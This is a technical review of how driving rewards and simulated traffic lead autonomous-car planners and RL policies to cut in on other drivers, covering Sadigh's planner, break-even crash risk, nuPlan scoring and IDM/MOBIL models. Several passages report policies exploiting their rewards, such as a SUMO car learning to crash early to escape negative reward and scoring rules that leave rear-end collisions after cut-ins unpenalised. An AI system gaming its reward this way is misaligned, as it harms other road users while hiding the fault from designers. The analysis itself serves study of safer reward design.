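In work by Sadigh and colleagues, a planner whose only task was to reach its goal quickly merged in front of a simulated human driver, though nobody had programmed it to cut in. On a poster about the work, they contrast this plan, which anticipates that the human will brake, with one that treats the human as a moving obstacle. The second plan assumes the human won't react, so it is conservative and merges behind. Because the plans differ in this assumption, comparing them is close to a direct test of whether the car cuts in because it predicts that the human will brake. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a longer account, reports that planning around the human's response is also more efficient.

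Their test with real people supports a narrower claim. Ten licensed drivers drove in the simulator alongside the planner's car, using a steering wheel and pedals. In one scenario, the car's reward included an extra term that increased as the human slowed down. The car moved in front of the participants, and they slowed down far more than chance could explain. In the control condition, the car was rewarded only for avoiding collisions and going fast, and it did not disturb the human's driving.

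In that control condition, the car was selfish and had a model of how to make people brake, but it did not cut in. Presumably it had nothing to gain from the other lane, which puts this case below the lower end of the range in the merge calculation. The experiment with people shows that a planner can make real drivers slow down when it is rewarded for doing so. The evidence that a planner that is merely selfish will do this comes from the simulated driver.

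The extra term made the car competitive rather than indifferent because it rewarded the car for the human's loss. Suppose the merge calculation keeps the same collision penalty but counts each second the follower loses to braking as a second gained by the ego vehicle. The competitive policy would then cut in even if the ego vehicle lost up to four seconds by doing so, whereas the indifferent policy needs a gain of at least two seconds. A test could distinguish the policies by offering each two merges that are equally good for the ego vehicle, only one of which makes the follower brake. The competitive policy would reliably choose the merge that causes braking, while the indifferent policy's choice would depend on accidents of training.

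The distinction also affects how much weight a designer has to put on the follower's interests. When the ego vehicle loses almost nothing by driving considerately, a very small weight is enough to change what an indifferent policy does. When it gains a lot by going first, a small weight makes no difference, which may be why, at angles below about 30°, Crosato's car hardly changed its behaviour towards pedestrians.

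*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) argues that earlier planners had objectives just as selfish as those of planners like Sadigh's. The selfishness did little harm because the earlier planners predicted cautiously what people would do and then kept out of the way. If anything, their cars were too timid. Cars started to cut in and to creep forward at junctions once planners began to account for people's reactions.

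Sadigh gives a friendlier account of the same behaviour in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, calling the resulting actions "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". This is partly right, because human drivers also nudge into a busy lane to get others to make room, and a car that never did so might never merge. The method can also benefit other people. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, used the same kind of planner to make human drivers open up space, so that autonomous cars could travel close together and the road could carry more traffic. How a car uses its influence depends on its reward, and a model of human responses helps it get whatever that reward favours.

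### How trial and error reaches the same place

Most of the policies in the earlier experiments had no model of other drivers' responses. The planner's calculation shows what they had to do without. Let u be the ego vehicle's action, h the human's response to it, and R the ego vehicle's reward. A small change in u changes the reward by

dR/du = ∂R/∂u + (∂R/∂h) · (dh/du)

The first term is the direct effect of the action, and the second is what the ego vehicle gains by changing the human's behaviour. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles sets dh/du to zero, so the second term disappears. Sadigh and colleagues' planner calculated that term from the model.

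A policy trained by trial and error never calculates either term. It tries an action and receives the total, with the human's response already included. Suppose that during training it cuts in 1,000 times on the follower from the merge example. In 999 cases the follower brakes and the ego vehicle gains 4. In the other case they crash and the ego vehicle loses 2,000. The average is about +2, the same value as before, so the training algorithm makes cutting in more likely. If the simulated followers never braked, every attempt would end in a crash and the policy would learn not to cut in, even with the same reward function.

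The learner does not need to represent the follower as a driver, or to predict or intend the follower's braking. A network might still learn something like a prediction of the follower's behaviour, but the argument holds whether or not it does. Crosato's selfish car treated a pedestrian who had noticed it differently from one who had not, so it had at least learned which situations tend to end well.

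Planning and trial and error go wrong in different ways because they get other drivers' reactions from different sources. Sadigh's planner predicted those reactions with a model fitted to human driving, which an engineer could replace if it seemed too optimistic. A trained policy learns from the reactions of the drivers in its simulator. What it learns is spread through the network's weights, so correcting it takes more training. The policy also has to try cutting in by chance before it can learn that the manoeuvre works, whereas a planner can find it at the first attempt.

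In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated a car that starts with a general driver model and tests the driver behind it to fill in the details. The car alternated between five seconds of watching and five seconds of provoking a reaction. After 50 seconds, it estimated the follower's preferred speed at 23.6 m/s, when the true value was 25. A version that only watched estimated 19.9 m/s, roughly its own speed, because the follower could not go faster than the car in front. The probing car then used its estimate to block fast drivers until they changed lanes. Wang and colleagues meant this to help those drivers find a wide gap in the faster lane, but the same estimate would be just as useful to a car trained to take the gap itself.

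### Why the driver who will not yield does better

The calculation treats the follower's braking as a fixed fact about the world. But the follower has a choice as well, and the follower's best choice depends on what the ego vehicle seems likely to do. Game theorists call this kind of situation chicken, after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. With the payoffs from the merge, it looks like this (the ego vehicle's payoff comes first):

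| | Follower brakes | Follower holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle cuts in** | +4, −6 | −2,000, −2,000 |
| **Ego vehicle waits** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Two of the four outcomes are stable, meaning that neither driver would gain by changing only its own choice. Either the ego vehicle cuts in and the follower brakes, or the ego vehicle waits and the follower drives on. Each driver prefers the outcome in which the other yields, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do.

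Even a weak expectation of a cut-in can be enough to make the follower brake. A follower who brakes for no reason loses 2, and one who fails to brake when necessary loses 2,000, so braking is the better choice once the follower puts the chance of a cut-in above about 1 in 1,000. The ego vehicle should cut in only if it is at least 99.8 per cent sure that the follower will brake. Other drivers will usually have already made room for a car they expect to go ahead regardless, so it collects the 4 at little risk. A car known for giving way has to wait more often, even if its trip is just as urgent.

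A selfish policy can end up in the stronger position without bluffing. If the simulated drivers always yield, the policy never learns to back down, and its behaviour is fixed after training. Sadigh's planner had that position by assumption, because it treated the encounter as a leader-follower game in which the car acts and the human responds as best they can. The human in the model never tries to change the car's behaviour by punishing it.

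Real people adapt when they meet the same robot repeatedly, as Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) found in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. In one of their experiments, 20 participants drove a simulated car alongside an autonomous one. Existing methods for influencing people worked in the first few encounters, then lost their effect as the participants learned to avoid or ignore the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a driver who has been cut off several times speeds up to keep the autonomous car out. In the game of chicken, that driver has moved from the left-hand column to the right. A policy that still relies on the driver braking would keep cutting in, and both would lose 2,000.

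### What a collision penalty leaves uncovered

A penalty for collisions protects the follower from the very worst merges, because a crash with the follower is also a crash for the ego vehicle. If the gap is so small that no follower could stop in time, the policy receives the full penalty and learns not to merge.

When the follower can avoid a crash by braking hard, raising the crash penalty makes the selfish policy more selective about gaps but does not make it agree with a policy that counts both drivers. If the ego vehicle's crash penalty in the merge calculation rises from 2,000 to 10,000, the range of disagreement moves from 2–10 seconds to 10–18 seconds. The range stays 8 seconds wide because its width, c + o · F, does not depend on the ego vehicle's own penalty. If the followers in a simulator always brake, the crash probability is zero, and a penalty of any size has no effect on the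 decision.

This calculation somewhat understates the penalty's effect because it holds the crash risk constant. In practice, merging into a larger gap is less likely to cause a crash and also requires less braking from the driver behind. A policy penalized for collisions will therefore tend to choose larger gaps, which benefits the follower too. The size of that benefit depends on how closely hard braking correlates with crashes in the training traffic. If followers react instantly, merges can force them to brake firmly every time without ever causing a crash.

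In simulations by Sun and colleagues, a safety term did not stop a selfish car from cutting in on human drivers. The car, a baseline for a more courteous one, had an objective with terms for safety, speed, comfort and distance from its goal. It still merged into a small gap in front of a human driver, who braked to let it in. At a junction, it immediately turned left across the path of an oncoming driver, who also had to brake. Neither encounter ended in a crash, so the safety term worked as designed. These are single plotted runs with simulated humans, so they show that the behaviour can occur despite a safety term, but not how common it is.

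A penalty for the ego vehicle's own collisions also doesn't count crashes between other vehicles. If the car behind the ego vehicle brakes hard and a third car hits it from behind, highway-env's collision term stays at zero, and the ego vehicle keeps earning its reward for speed.

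## Which parts of an ordinary driving reward make a policy aggressive or timid?

highway-env's faster variant doesn't even register a crash between two other cars, because its source code checks only for collisions that involve the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's own crash is then the main thing that makes a manoeuvre expensive. Most terms in an ordinary driving reward make a policy more aggressive or more timid by changing how much risk of that crash is worth taking.

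### The break-even crash risk

Suppose a car is stuck behind a slower one and can either wait for a comfortable gap or cut into a small one now. If cutting in works, the car earns g more than it would by waiting. If it fails, the car pays the collision penalty C. A crash usually ends the episode as well, so the car also loses L, the reward it would have gone on to earn. With a crash probability of p, cutting in beats waiting on average when

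g − p · (C + L) > 0

so the break-even crash risk is

p* = g / (C + L)

The best policy for this reward cuts in when the risk is below p* and waits when it is above. The merge calculation in the previous section used a single figure, 2,000, for everything the ego vehicle loses in a crash. Here we split that figure into C, which the designer sets directly, and L, which depends on several other settings and can be much larger.

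highway-env's default reward shows by how much. The code takes the amounts described earlier (up to 0.4 for speed and 0.1 for keeping right, less 1 for a crash), adds 1 and divides by 1.5, so that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Leaving the lane bonus aside, a second at 30 m/s earns 0.93, a second at 25 m/s earns 0.80, and a second at 20 m/s or less earns 0.67. A crash takes 0.67 off the second in which it happens.

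Suppose a car is doing 25 m/s with 30 of the episode's 40 seconds left. Cutting in lets it reach 30 m/s immediately instead of four seconds later, which gains it 4 · 0.133, or 0.53, in reward. A crash in the first second would lose it 27.7, made up of 27.1 in future reward (29 seconds at 0.93) and the collision penalty of 0.67, which is less than 3 per cent of the total. So p* is 0.53 / 27.7, or about 1.9 per cent, and the best policy cuts in whenever the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 52.

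Two settings that look like technicalities move this figure a good deal:

| Discount factor per second | p* with rescaling (the default) | p* without rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.8 | 9.0% | 22.7% |

Rescaling matters because adding 1 to every step's reward rewards the car for staying in the episode. A crash ends the episode early, so the car stops collecting the extra 1. The documentation says that shifting all rewards by the same amount leaves the best policy unchanged, but this assumes that every episode lasts equally long. Rescaling also makes p* more sensitive to the penalty. Doubling the penalty to 2 lowers p* from 1.9 to 1.1 per cent with rescaling, but only from 6.3 to 5.9 per cent without it.

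Discounting favours aggression because the gain from cutting in comes within seconds, while most of the loss from a crash comes later. Farama Foundation's *Getting Started*, the tutorial for highway-env, trains its example policy with a discount factor of 0.8. At that setting, a reward ten seconds away counts for 11 per cent of its value, and the acceptable crash risk is nearly five times what it would be without discounting. The factor applies per step, so its effect over a given time depends on how many steps the simulator takes per second. Poots's 0.99, at ten steps a second, discounts about as fast as 0.90 would in highway-env.

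### Speed, progress and overtaking

A reward for speed increases g by an amount that depends on when the episode ends. In highway-env, episodes last a fixed time, so each second of faster driving adds reward. MetaDrive's default reward is for distance and speed. On a route of fixed length, both totals are the same whether the trip takes one minute or two, because a slower car collects smaller amounts for longer. Without discounting, waiting four seconds for a better gap would therefore not reduce the total, and the car would have no reason to hurry. With Poots's discounting, the same wait reduces the value of all later reward by a third. Designers who think of the discount factor only as a training setting may therefore change how impatient the car is without meaning to.

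Other progress terms penalize waiting directly. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found published rewards that penalize the car for every time step or for standing still. For each second of waiting avoided, g increases by the size of the penalty, which pushes the policy towards smaller gaps.

Three of the reviewed publications also gave a bonus for overtaking, meant for cases where passing a slow vehicle saves time at little risk. The speed term already rewards the time saved, so the bonus rewards it a second time. In the highway-env example, a bonus equal to one second of full-speed reward would increase the gain by half and raise p* from 1.9 to 2.9 per cent. It would also reward passing a car that was not slowing the ego vehicle down. Knox and colleagues list passing other vehicles among the terms that reward a way of driving instead of a result, and warn that a policy may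 collect such a reward while driving worse overall.

### When a crash ends the episode

Ending the episode at a crash normally makes a policy more careful, because the car loses all later reward. If that later reward is negative, ending the episode makes the policy less careful, because crashing avoids the loss. Once the avoided loss is larger than the crash penalty, crashing earns more total reward than driving on.

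A developer's project notes, *reward redesign*, describe this happening in SUMO, the simulator that Poots used. Every term in the reward was zero or negative, and the car lost about 0.5 per step, or 2,500 over a full episode of 5,000 steps. The collision penalty was only 1. Crashing at step 100 avoided about 2,400 of that loss, and the car learned to crash early. These are one person's notes on one project, but the arithmetic leaves little doubt about the cause. highway-env does not allow negative rewards for the same reason.

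A penalty for delay can cause a crash even when nothing else is wrong. Abouelazm and colleagues' review describes an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the car's path. A human driver would wait, but a car penalised for each second of standing still may get a higher reward by driving into the obstacle, once the expected penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for the collision. The same penalty would favour forcing a way out of the lane when the car is behind a queue of traffic.

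Time limits also affect how much reward a policy loses by crashing. In highway-env, the undiscounted break-even risk rises from 1.9 per cent with thirty seconds left to 15 per cent with four seconds left, because less reward remains to lose. A policy that observes the time remaining could therefore learn to take more risks near the end. The default observation in highway-env does not include the time, so any such effect would be spread over the whole drive. Some training algorithms avoid the effect by treating the time limit as an interruption and estimating the reward that would have followed. A penalty for running out of time would be worse, because it would discourage waiting at a busy junction.

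### Crashes that count as somebody else's fault

Some scoring rules don't count certain collisions against the ego vehicle. nuPlan (2023), a benchmark built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, sorts collisions into five types. The ego vehicle is at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front bumper hits a moving road user, or if it has a side-on collision while not fully inside one lane. It is not at fault if it is standing still or if a moving vehicle hits it from behind.

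The rule takes no account of how recently the ego vehicle entered the lane, so if it cuts in and the follower hits its rear bumper, the collision carries no penalty. The rule does penalize the ego vehicle if the follower clips its side during the lane change. nuPlan's time-to-collision measure leaves out vehicles behind the ego vehicle, and the comfort score depends only on the ego vehicle's own movements.

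Suppose that a planner scores perfectly except that it covers 90 per cent of the distance the human driver covered, and that cutting in would raise this to 100. Progress has a weight of 5 out of 16, so cutting in would raise the score by 0.031. An at-fault collision with another vehicle multiplies the whole score by zero, so the break-even risk, p*, is 3.1 per cent. For a collision from behind, nuPlan applies no penalty and drops the other vehicle from later evaluation, so C + L is zero and cutting in scores better than waiting however likely that collision is. Progress beyond the human driver's earns nothing, which limits the incentive to cut in.

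The exemption has a good reason: most of the benchmark's traffic does not react, as Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) explain in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. If the ego vehicle stops a little earlier than the recorded driver did, the recorded car behind drives into it. Penalising such collisions would teach a planner never to be slower than the recorded driver. But nuPlan applies the same rule in its reactive mode, where the exemption is harder to justify because the car behind can brake.

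nuPlan was designed to grade planners, but a score can also become a reward. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) reports training on a related score that has at-fault collisions among its safety terms. With the safety terms alone, the policy scored 72.0 out of 100. Adding progress raised this to 82.4, and adding comfort raised it to 85.3. Some of that improvement was built in, because the final score itself counts progress and comfort. None of the terms measures how hard another driver had to brake.

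### An audit of published rewards

In 2021, Knox and colleagues checked how much crash risk is acceptable under researchers' rewards. Of 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, they examined ten closely, and nine gave enough detail for the calculation. For each reward, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crashing car the higher score, though presumably anyone with a stake in the car would rather leave it parked.

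For a finer test, they used what decision theorists call an indifference point. Staying parked is a certain outcome, and driving is a gamble between arriving and crashing halfway. The indifference point is the probability of arriving, q, at which the reward rates the two equally:

G(parked) = q · G(arrives) + (1 − q) · G(crashes halfway)

Here G is the total reward for the trip, without discounting. At that point, the car completes q / (1 − q) trips for every crash, plus the half-trip on which it crashes, so the distance per crash is

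(q / (1 − q) + 0.5) · length of the trip

Any policy that drives further than this between crashes is acceptable under the reward. Knox and colleagues compared the results with American crash statistics, including a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 to 17, made by multiplying the sober rate by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would have been acceptable. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, so its leniency is easier to excuse.

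The same method applies to highway-env's default reward. At a constant 30 m/s, an episode covers 1.2 km. Without rescaling, staying parked earns 0, a crash halfway earns 7 and a full drive earns 16, so crashing also scores higher than staying parked under this reward. Rescaling changes the totals to 26.7, 18.0 and 37.3, so staying parked scores higher than crashing. The indifference point, where driving and staying parked earn the same on average, is then a 0.45 chance of finishing without a crash, or one crash every 1.6 km.

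This test is about whole trips, and a policy already driving on a motorway can rarely choose to stay parked. It also measures what a reward permits, and a trained policy may drive much better than that. The test is relevant to aggressive driving because most of these rewards only lightly penalize crashes, the one harm to other people that they include. A reward that barely deters the ego vehicle's own crashes cannot do much to deter the near misses that tend to go with them.

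Later reviews describe rewards built in much the same way. In Abouelazm and colleagues' 2024 review, 13 publications simply added their terms together and nine set the weights by hand. The only framework the reviewers found for checking a reward was Knox and colleagues' manual one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls a weighted sum typical, and warns that too many terms can send conflicting signals. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists five studies with a braking term. It groups these terms under comfort, which suggests that they concern the ego vehicle's own braking.

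### Cars that will not go

Replacing lenient penalties with enormous ones makes the policy too timid. As C grows, p* shrinks towards zero, until the expected penalty for any risky move exceeds its gain and standing still becomes the best policy.

The danger is greatest early in training, when the policy can barely drive. If half of its attempts end in a crash, staying put is the better choice. But a car that stays put gets no driving experience, so it never learns to crash less, and staying put remains the better choice. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this as an argument for lenient penalties. They suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. nuPlan's scoring guards against the same failure by giving zero to any planner that covers less than 20 per cent of the human driver's distance.

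Even planners that involve no training can freeze. In 2010, Trautman and Krause described the "freezing robot problem" for robots moving among pedestrians. In a dense enough crowd, a planner that predicts each person's path separately finds every way forward blocked, and the robot stops. They argued that better predictions of each person would not solve this, because people in crowds make room for one another and the planner has to account for that. Their remedy raises the same problem as in the previous section, since a car whose planner assumes others will make room can also cut in.

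Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) produced both timid and aggressive policies while tuning one reward in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train a car in highway-env, with a penalty of 1 for collisions. When they rewarded every second the car kept moving, at any speed, the policy learned to avoid collisions but became too conservative. When they gave a large reward for high speed, the policy only accelerated and crashed early in its episodes. After they lowered the speed reward, the car kept switching between empty lanes, so they added a reward for staying in the right-hand lane.

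The break-even formula explains the timid version. If driving at 5 m/s earns the same reward as driving at 30 m/s, the policy gains nothing from a faster lane, so g is zero and no crash risk is worth taking. The flat reward for moving therefore caused the timidity as much as the collision penalty did.

The reckless version is harder to explain, because a larger speed reward increases L as well as g. In the highway-env example without rescaling or discounting, no speed reward, however large, can raise p* above 6.9 per cent. Accelerating into the first obstacle loses most of the available reward, so it was probably not the best policy even under that reward function. Training may have settled on a habit that brought immediate reward. Heavy discounting would make that more likely, and so would the form of the reward function if, like the final version, it gave nothing for any step in which the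 car slowed down. Srinivasan and colleagues describe these stages in a few sentences, without crash counts or the size of the large reward, so their account mainly illustrates the problem.

They also chose each change by watching how the trained car drove, as did all eight research teams who described their methods to Knox and colleagues. This reveals visible faults in the ego vehicle, such as crashing or dawdling. But a designer who isn't looking at the car behind may stop tuning once the ego vehicle drives smoothly.

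### Why tuning does not put a price on braking

A setting between the reckless and frozen extremes can give brisk driving with few crashes, but it still gives the policy no reason to avoid inconveniencing the driver behind. Suppose the car can merge into either of two gaps that offer the same speed and the same crash risk, but in one of them the follower has to brake at 3.2 m/s². The values of g, C, L and p are identical, so the two merges receive the same reward at every weighting. If the gap that forces the braking comes half a second sooner, the policy will prefer it whenever speed or time has any weight.

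Weighting the reward towards caution helps the driver behind only where hard braking and crash risk occur together. Beyond a certain point, more caution causes braking, because timid merges also make the drivers behind slow down. An ordinary reward does not distinguish these merges from considerate ones.

The surrounding vehicles in the same simulator do follow a rule about other people's braking. As Srinivasan and colleagues set it out, a simulated driver changes lane only if

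(own gain in acceleration) + politeness · (change in acceleration for the new and old followers) ≥ a threshold

and never if the new follower would have to brake harder than a fixed limit. Engineers wrote that rule by hand for the background traffic. The learning car's default reward has no counterpart to either part of it, although courtesy terms and SVO rewards supply something similar.

Risk-aware rewards partly address the problem by penalising dangerous situations as well as crashes. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) built a detailed one in *Balancing Progress and Safety* and tested it in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. At each step, the car earns up to 1 for progress and loses up to 1 for risk. Half of the risk penalty is based on fixed clearances around the car and half on how the vehicles are moving.

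For a car following another, the moving part compares the actual gap with the distance needed in the worst case:

safe gap = (ego vehicle's reaction distance + its braking distance) − leader's braking distance

The calculation assumes that the leader brakes at 8 m/s² while the ego vehicle accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at only 4 m/s². At 6 m/s, the top speed in these tests, the safe gap is about 7.4 m. The formula protects the ego vehicle from hitting the car ahead, but Abouelazm and colleagues give no matching calculation for the car behind, which would need the roles reversed. The fixed clearance could still penalise stopping within about 2 m of a follower's bumper, but it does not depend on how fast the follower is approaching.

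Crossing traffic gets better protection, because time to collision is the same for both vehicles whichever has to brake. The penalty begins at 7 seconds and grows as the time falls. At 1.5 seconds, it subtracts about 0.33 per step from the car's reward, while full-speed progress adds 1. Pulling out in front of another driver can therefore still increase the car's total reward if the danger passes quickly, for example because the other driver brakes and the time to collision rises again.

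The full reward reduced crashes. With traffic at half the maximum density, a policy trained on progress and traffic rules alone collided in 42.5 per cent of test runs. Adding terms for driving style and comfort lowered this to 35.5 per cent, and adding the risk term lowered it to 19.6 per cent. At full density the figures were 61.9, 62.7 and 38.8 per cent. The policy with the risk term also made more progress than the others, so it did not avoid crashes by refusing to move. However, it left the road more often than the policy with style and comfort terms but no risk term (7.3 against 0.2 per cent at half density). It still drove poorly, crashing in about a fifth of its runs even at half density, and some of its remaining faults may come from limited training.

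Abouelazm and colleagues did not measure how hard the other vehicles braked. Their risk term probably reduces hard braking at junctions, where cutting off another driver and risking a crash are nearly the same thing. In a motorway merge, however, the ego vehicle can cut off an alert driver with little risk of a crash. That driver brakes early and firmly, the clearances stay adequate, and the ego vehicle keeps the full reward for its progress.

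## How does simulated traffic teach a policy that others will give way?

In motorway simulations, a formula usually controls the car behind. It always brakes as soon as another car appears in front, and as hard as the simulator allows. A policy that trains among such cars can cut in thousands of times without a crash. In the merge calculation, a selfish policy in this situation cuts in for any gain, however small.

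### The formula that drives the follower

The most common formula is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced to reproduce jams on German motorways. At every moment, it sets a car's acceleration from the car's speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, and the speed Δv at which that gap is closing:

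acceleration = a · [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + v · T + v · Δv / (2 · √(a · b))

The first two terms in the bracket describe driving on an empty road. The car accelerates at up to a, and its acceleration falls to zero as it approaches its preferred speed v₀. The exponent δ, usually 4, sets how late the fall starts.

The last term is the braking. It is the square of the ratio between the gap the driver wants, s*, and the actual gap, so halving the actual gap quadruples the braking. The desired gap has three parts: a minimum distance s₀ for standing traffic, a distance that grows with speed and is set by the time gap T, and an allowance for closing speed that depends on b, the braking the driver finds comfortable. A car that has enough room when it approaches an obstacle ends up braking at roughly b. In an emergency, it brakes harder than the minimum needed to avoid a collision,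 which brings the situation back under control and makes the model collision-free.

Common settings are a time gap of 1.5 s, a minimum gap of 2 m, an acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 1.5 m/s². In the merge from the opening section, the follower is doing 28 m/s, the ego vehicle 20 m/s, and the gap is 12 m. The follower's desired gap is then

s* = 2 + 28 · 1.5 + (28 · 8) / (2 · √1.5) = 2 + 42 + 91.5 = 135.5 m

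The actual gap is about an eleventh of that, so the formula gives a braking rate of about 127 m/s². A real car can brake at only 8 or 9 m/s². The follower's braking therefore depends entirely on the simulator's cap. With a cap of 8 m/s², the two cars' speeds match after one second, with 8 of the 12 metres left.

The figure is absurd because the model wasn't built for merges. Treiber and colleagues wrote it for a single lane, where gaps shrink gradually, but a car that cuts in shortens the gap instantly. *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) addresses this problem. In its simulation, a car merges 10 m ahead of another while both are doing 80 km/h. The gap isn't closing, so there is no immediate danger, yet the IDM follower brakes at the cap of 8 m/s². A modified version, meant for adaptive cruise control, brakes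 at no more than 2 m/s². Kesting and colleagues argue that people treat such a cut-in as only mildly critical because they trust the driver ahead not to brake suddenly for no reason.

This makes IDM traffic a poor way to measure aggression. In a mild cut-in, the follower brakes much harder than a person would, so counting hard braking overstates how much the policy imposes on other drivers. In a severe cut-in, the follower reacts without delay and prevents a crash that a person might not have avoided.

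### Perfect reflexes and no memory

The IDM contains no explicit reaction time. In the earlier example, the follower needed to brake at 3.2 m/s² to keep a 2 m margin with no delay, and at 4.7 m/s² with a delay of 0.4 seconds. With a delay of half a second, it needs 5.3 m/s², because the gap shrinks by 4 m before it starts braking.

The same arithmetic gives the smallest gap into which the ego vehicle can merge without being hit. If the follower reacts after τ seconds and then brakes at its cap B, while the ego vehicle holds its speed, that gap is

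smallest gap = Δv · τ + Δv² / (2 · B)

For a closing speed of 8 m/s, it comes to:

| Braking cap | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 4.0 m | 8.0 m | 12.0 m |
| 4.5 m/s² | 7.1 m | 11.1 m | 15.1 m |
| 3 m/s² | 10.7 m | 14.7 m | 18.7 m |

A policy trained with the highest cap and no delay could repeatedly merge 5 m in front of the follower without crashing. If the driver behind had a one-second delay, each of those merges would end in a crash unless someone swerved. The table also implies that giving the simulated cars weaker brakes teaches the policy to leave more room, even though it makes the traffic less realistic in an emergency.

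One of Kesting and colleagues' simulations resembles the merge example. An IDM car doing 110 km/h suddenly has another car 10 m ahead of it doing 80 km/h. The IDM car brakes at nearly 8 m/s² and never gets closer than 5.5 m. A driver who took 0.7 seconds to react would have hit the car in front. Kesting and colleagues mention that a longer interval between updates of the formula can stand in for a reaction time, so the simulator's time step may also affect how bold a policy becomes.

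The formula has no memory either. Its only inputs are speed, gap and closing speed, so a follower that the ego vehicle has cut off ten times responds to the eleventh exactly as it did to the first. Unlike the repeatedly cut-off driver in Sagheb and colleagues' example, it never speeds up to shut the ego vehicle out, so it is always in the left-hand column in the game of chicken.

A policy that learns by trial and error among such followers never experiences the 1-in-1,000 crash from the merge calculation, so every attempt makes it more likely to cut in again. Cutting in is also easy to discover, because an untrained policy merges more or less at random, often into gaps that are far too small, and many of those merges succeed because IDM followers give way.

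Simulated traffic that gives way does not make aggression inevitable. It removes a reason to wait for a comfortable gap, but the policy has a reason to take a smaller one only if doing so earns more reward. If a comfortable gap comes along just as soon, the policy gains nothing by taking the small one.

### Simulated drivers have manners that the learner lacks

The IDM controls only speed, so simulators need a second rule for changing lanes. A common one is MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes"), which Srinivasan and colleagues set out for their background traffic. A politeness factor p weights the followers' gain or loss against the driver's own, and a safety condition limits how hard the new follower may have to brake. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* expresses both the benefit of a lane and the risk of moving into it as accelerations, which a model such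 as the IDM can supply. Typical settings are 0.2 m/s² for the threshold that the weighted total must exceed, 4 m/s² for the braking limit and between 0 and 0.5 for p. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) describes a positive p as altruism, zero as egoism and a negative p as aggressiveness. In social value orientation, tan φ plays the same part as p, so a politeness of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of about 27°.

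Suppose a MOBIL driver were in the ego vehicle's place, 12 m ahead of the follower and 8 m/s slower. Under the IDM, the follower would brake at 127 m/s², far above the limit of 4 m/s², so the driver would stay on the ramp. If the follower's preferred speed were 30 m/s, the rule would allow this merge only with a gap of about 66 m or more, nearly twice the 34 m that the United Nations formula requires.

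The assertive merge, at 27 m/s and 30 m ahead of the IDM follower, passes the safety condition because the follower brakes at 3.2 m/s². Whether the driver merges then depends on the politeness factor p. The follower's acceleration falls by 3.4 m/s², so with p at 0.5 and nobody behind on the ramp, the merging driver must gain more than 1.9 m/s² of acceleration to justify the merge, compared with only 0.2 m/s² when p is zero.

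Even a simulated driver that is set to be selfish must obey the safety condition. A policy rewarded for speed and penalized for collisions has no such limit, so it learns to drive among cars that are less aggressive toward it than it is toward them. This makes its aggression safer and increases the reward it earns.

Politeness can also reward bad behaviour by the learner. The rule counts the old follower's gain, so a polite driver changes lanes partly to relieve the car behind. If the ego vehicle tailgates at 25 m/s with a gap of 10 m, the IDM calculates that it should brake hard, and that its acceleration would improve by 15.6 m/s² if the driver ahead left the lane. At a politeness of 0.2, this adds 3.1 m/s² to that driver's incentive to change lanes, enough to make them accept a noticeably worse lane. This assumes that the simulator applies the car-following formula to the ego vehicle too.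 If it does, the policy could learn that tailgating makes the drivers ahead move over.

### Recorded traffic gives no way at all

At the opposite extreme, in log replay, the surrounding vehicles repeat the paths that real cars drove, whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle merges 12 m ahead of a recorded car doing 28 m/s and stays at 20 m/s, the recorded car hits it 1.5 seconds later.

The ego vehicle can avoid a collision in that merge only by speeding up. At 3 m/s² it needs 2.7 seconds to reach 28 m/s, and the recorded car gains 10.7 m on it in that time, leaving a gap of 1.3 m. In log replay the ego vehicle has to make the whole adjustment, whereas an IDM follower would adjust to whatever the ego vehicle did. The cautious planner that Sadigh and colleagues compared with theirs also assumes that other drivers won't respond, because it treats people as moving obstacles.

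Log replay does not necessarily produce considerate policies. It teaches caution towards the car behind only if the reward counts collisions from behind, which nuPlan's at-fault rule does not. A reward that penalises only contact also permits a clearance of 1.3 m at motorway speed, which would frighten a real driver.

The third difficulty is that the recorded drivers gave way to somebody else. If the ego vehicle replaces a car that merged, the follower in the recording may have slowed to let that car in. If so, it will slow at the same point on every replay, and a policy that merges there benefits from a gap it did nothing to create. If the policy arrives two seconds later, the gap may have closed. A policy could learn from this that gaps open whenever it needs to merge, or that other drivers never make room, depending on how closely it keeps to the recorded driver's timing.

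### Eight kinds of traffic for the same planner

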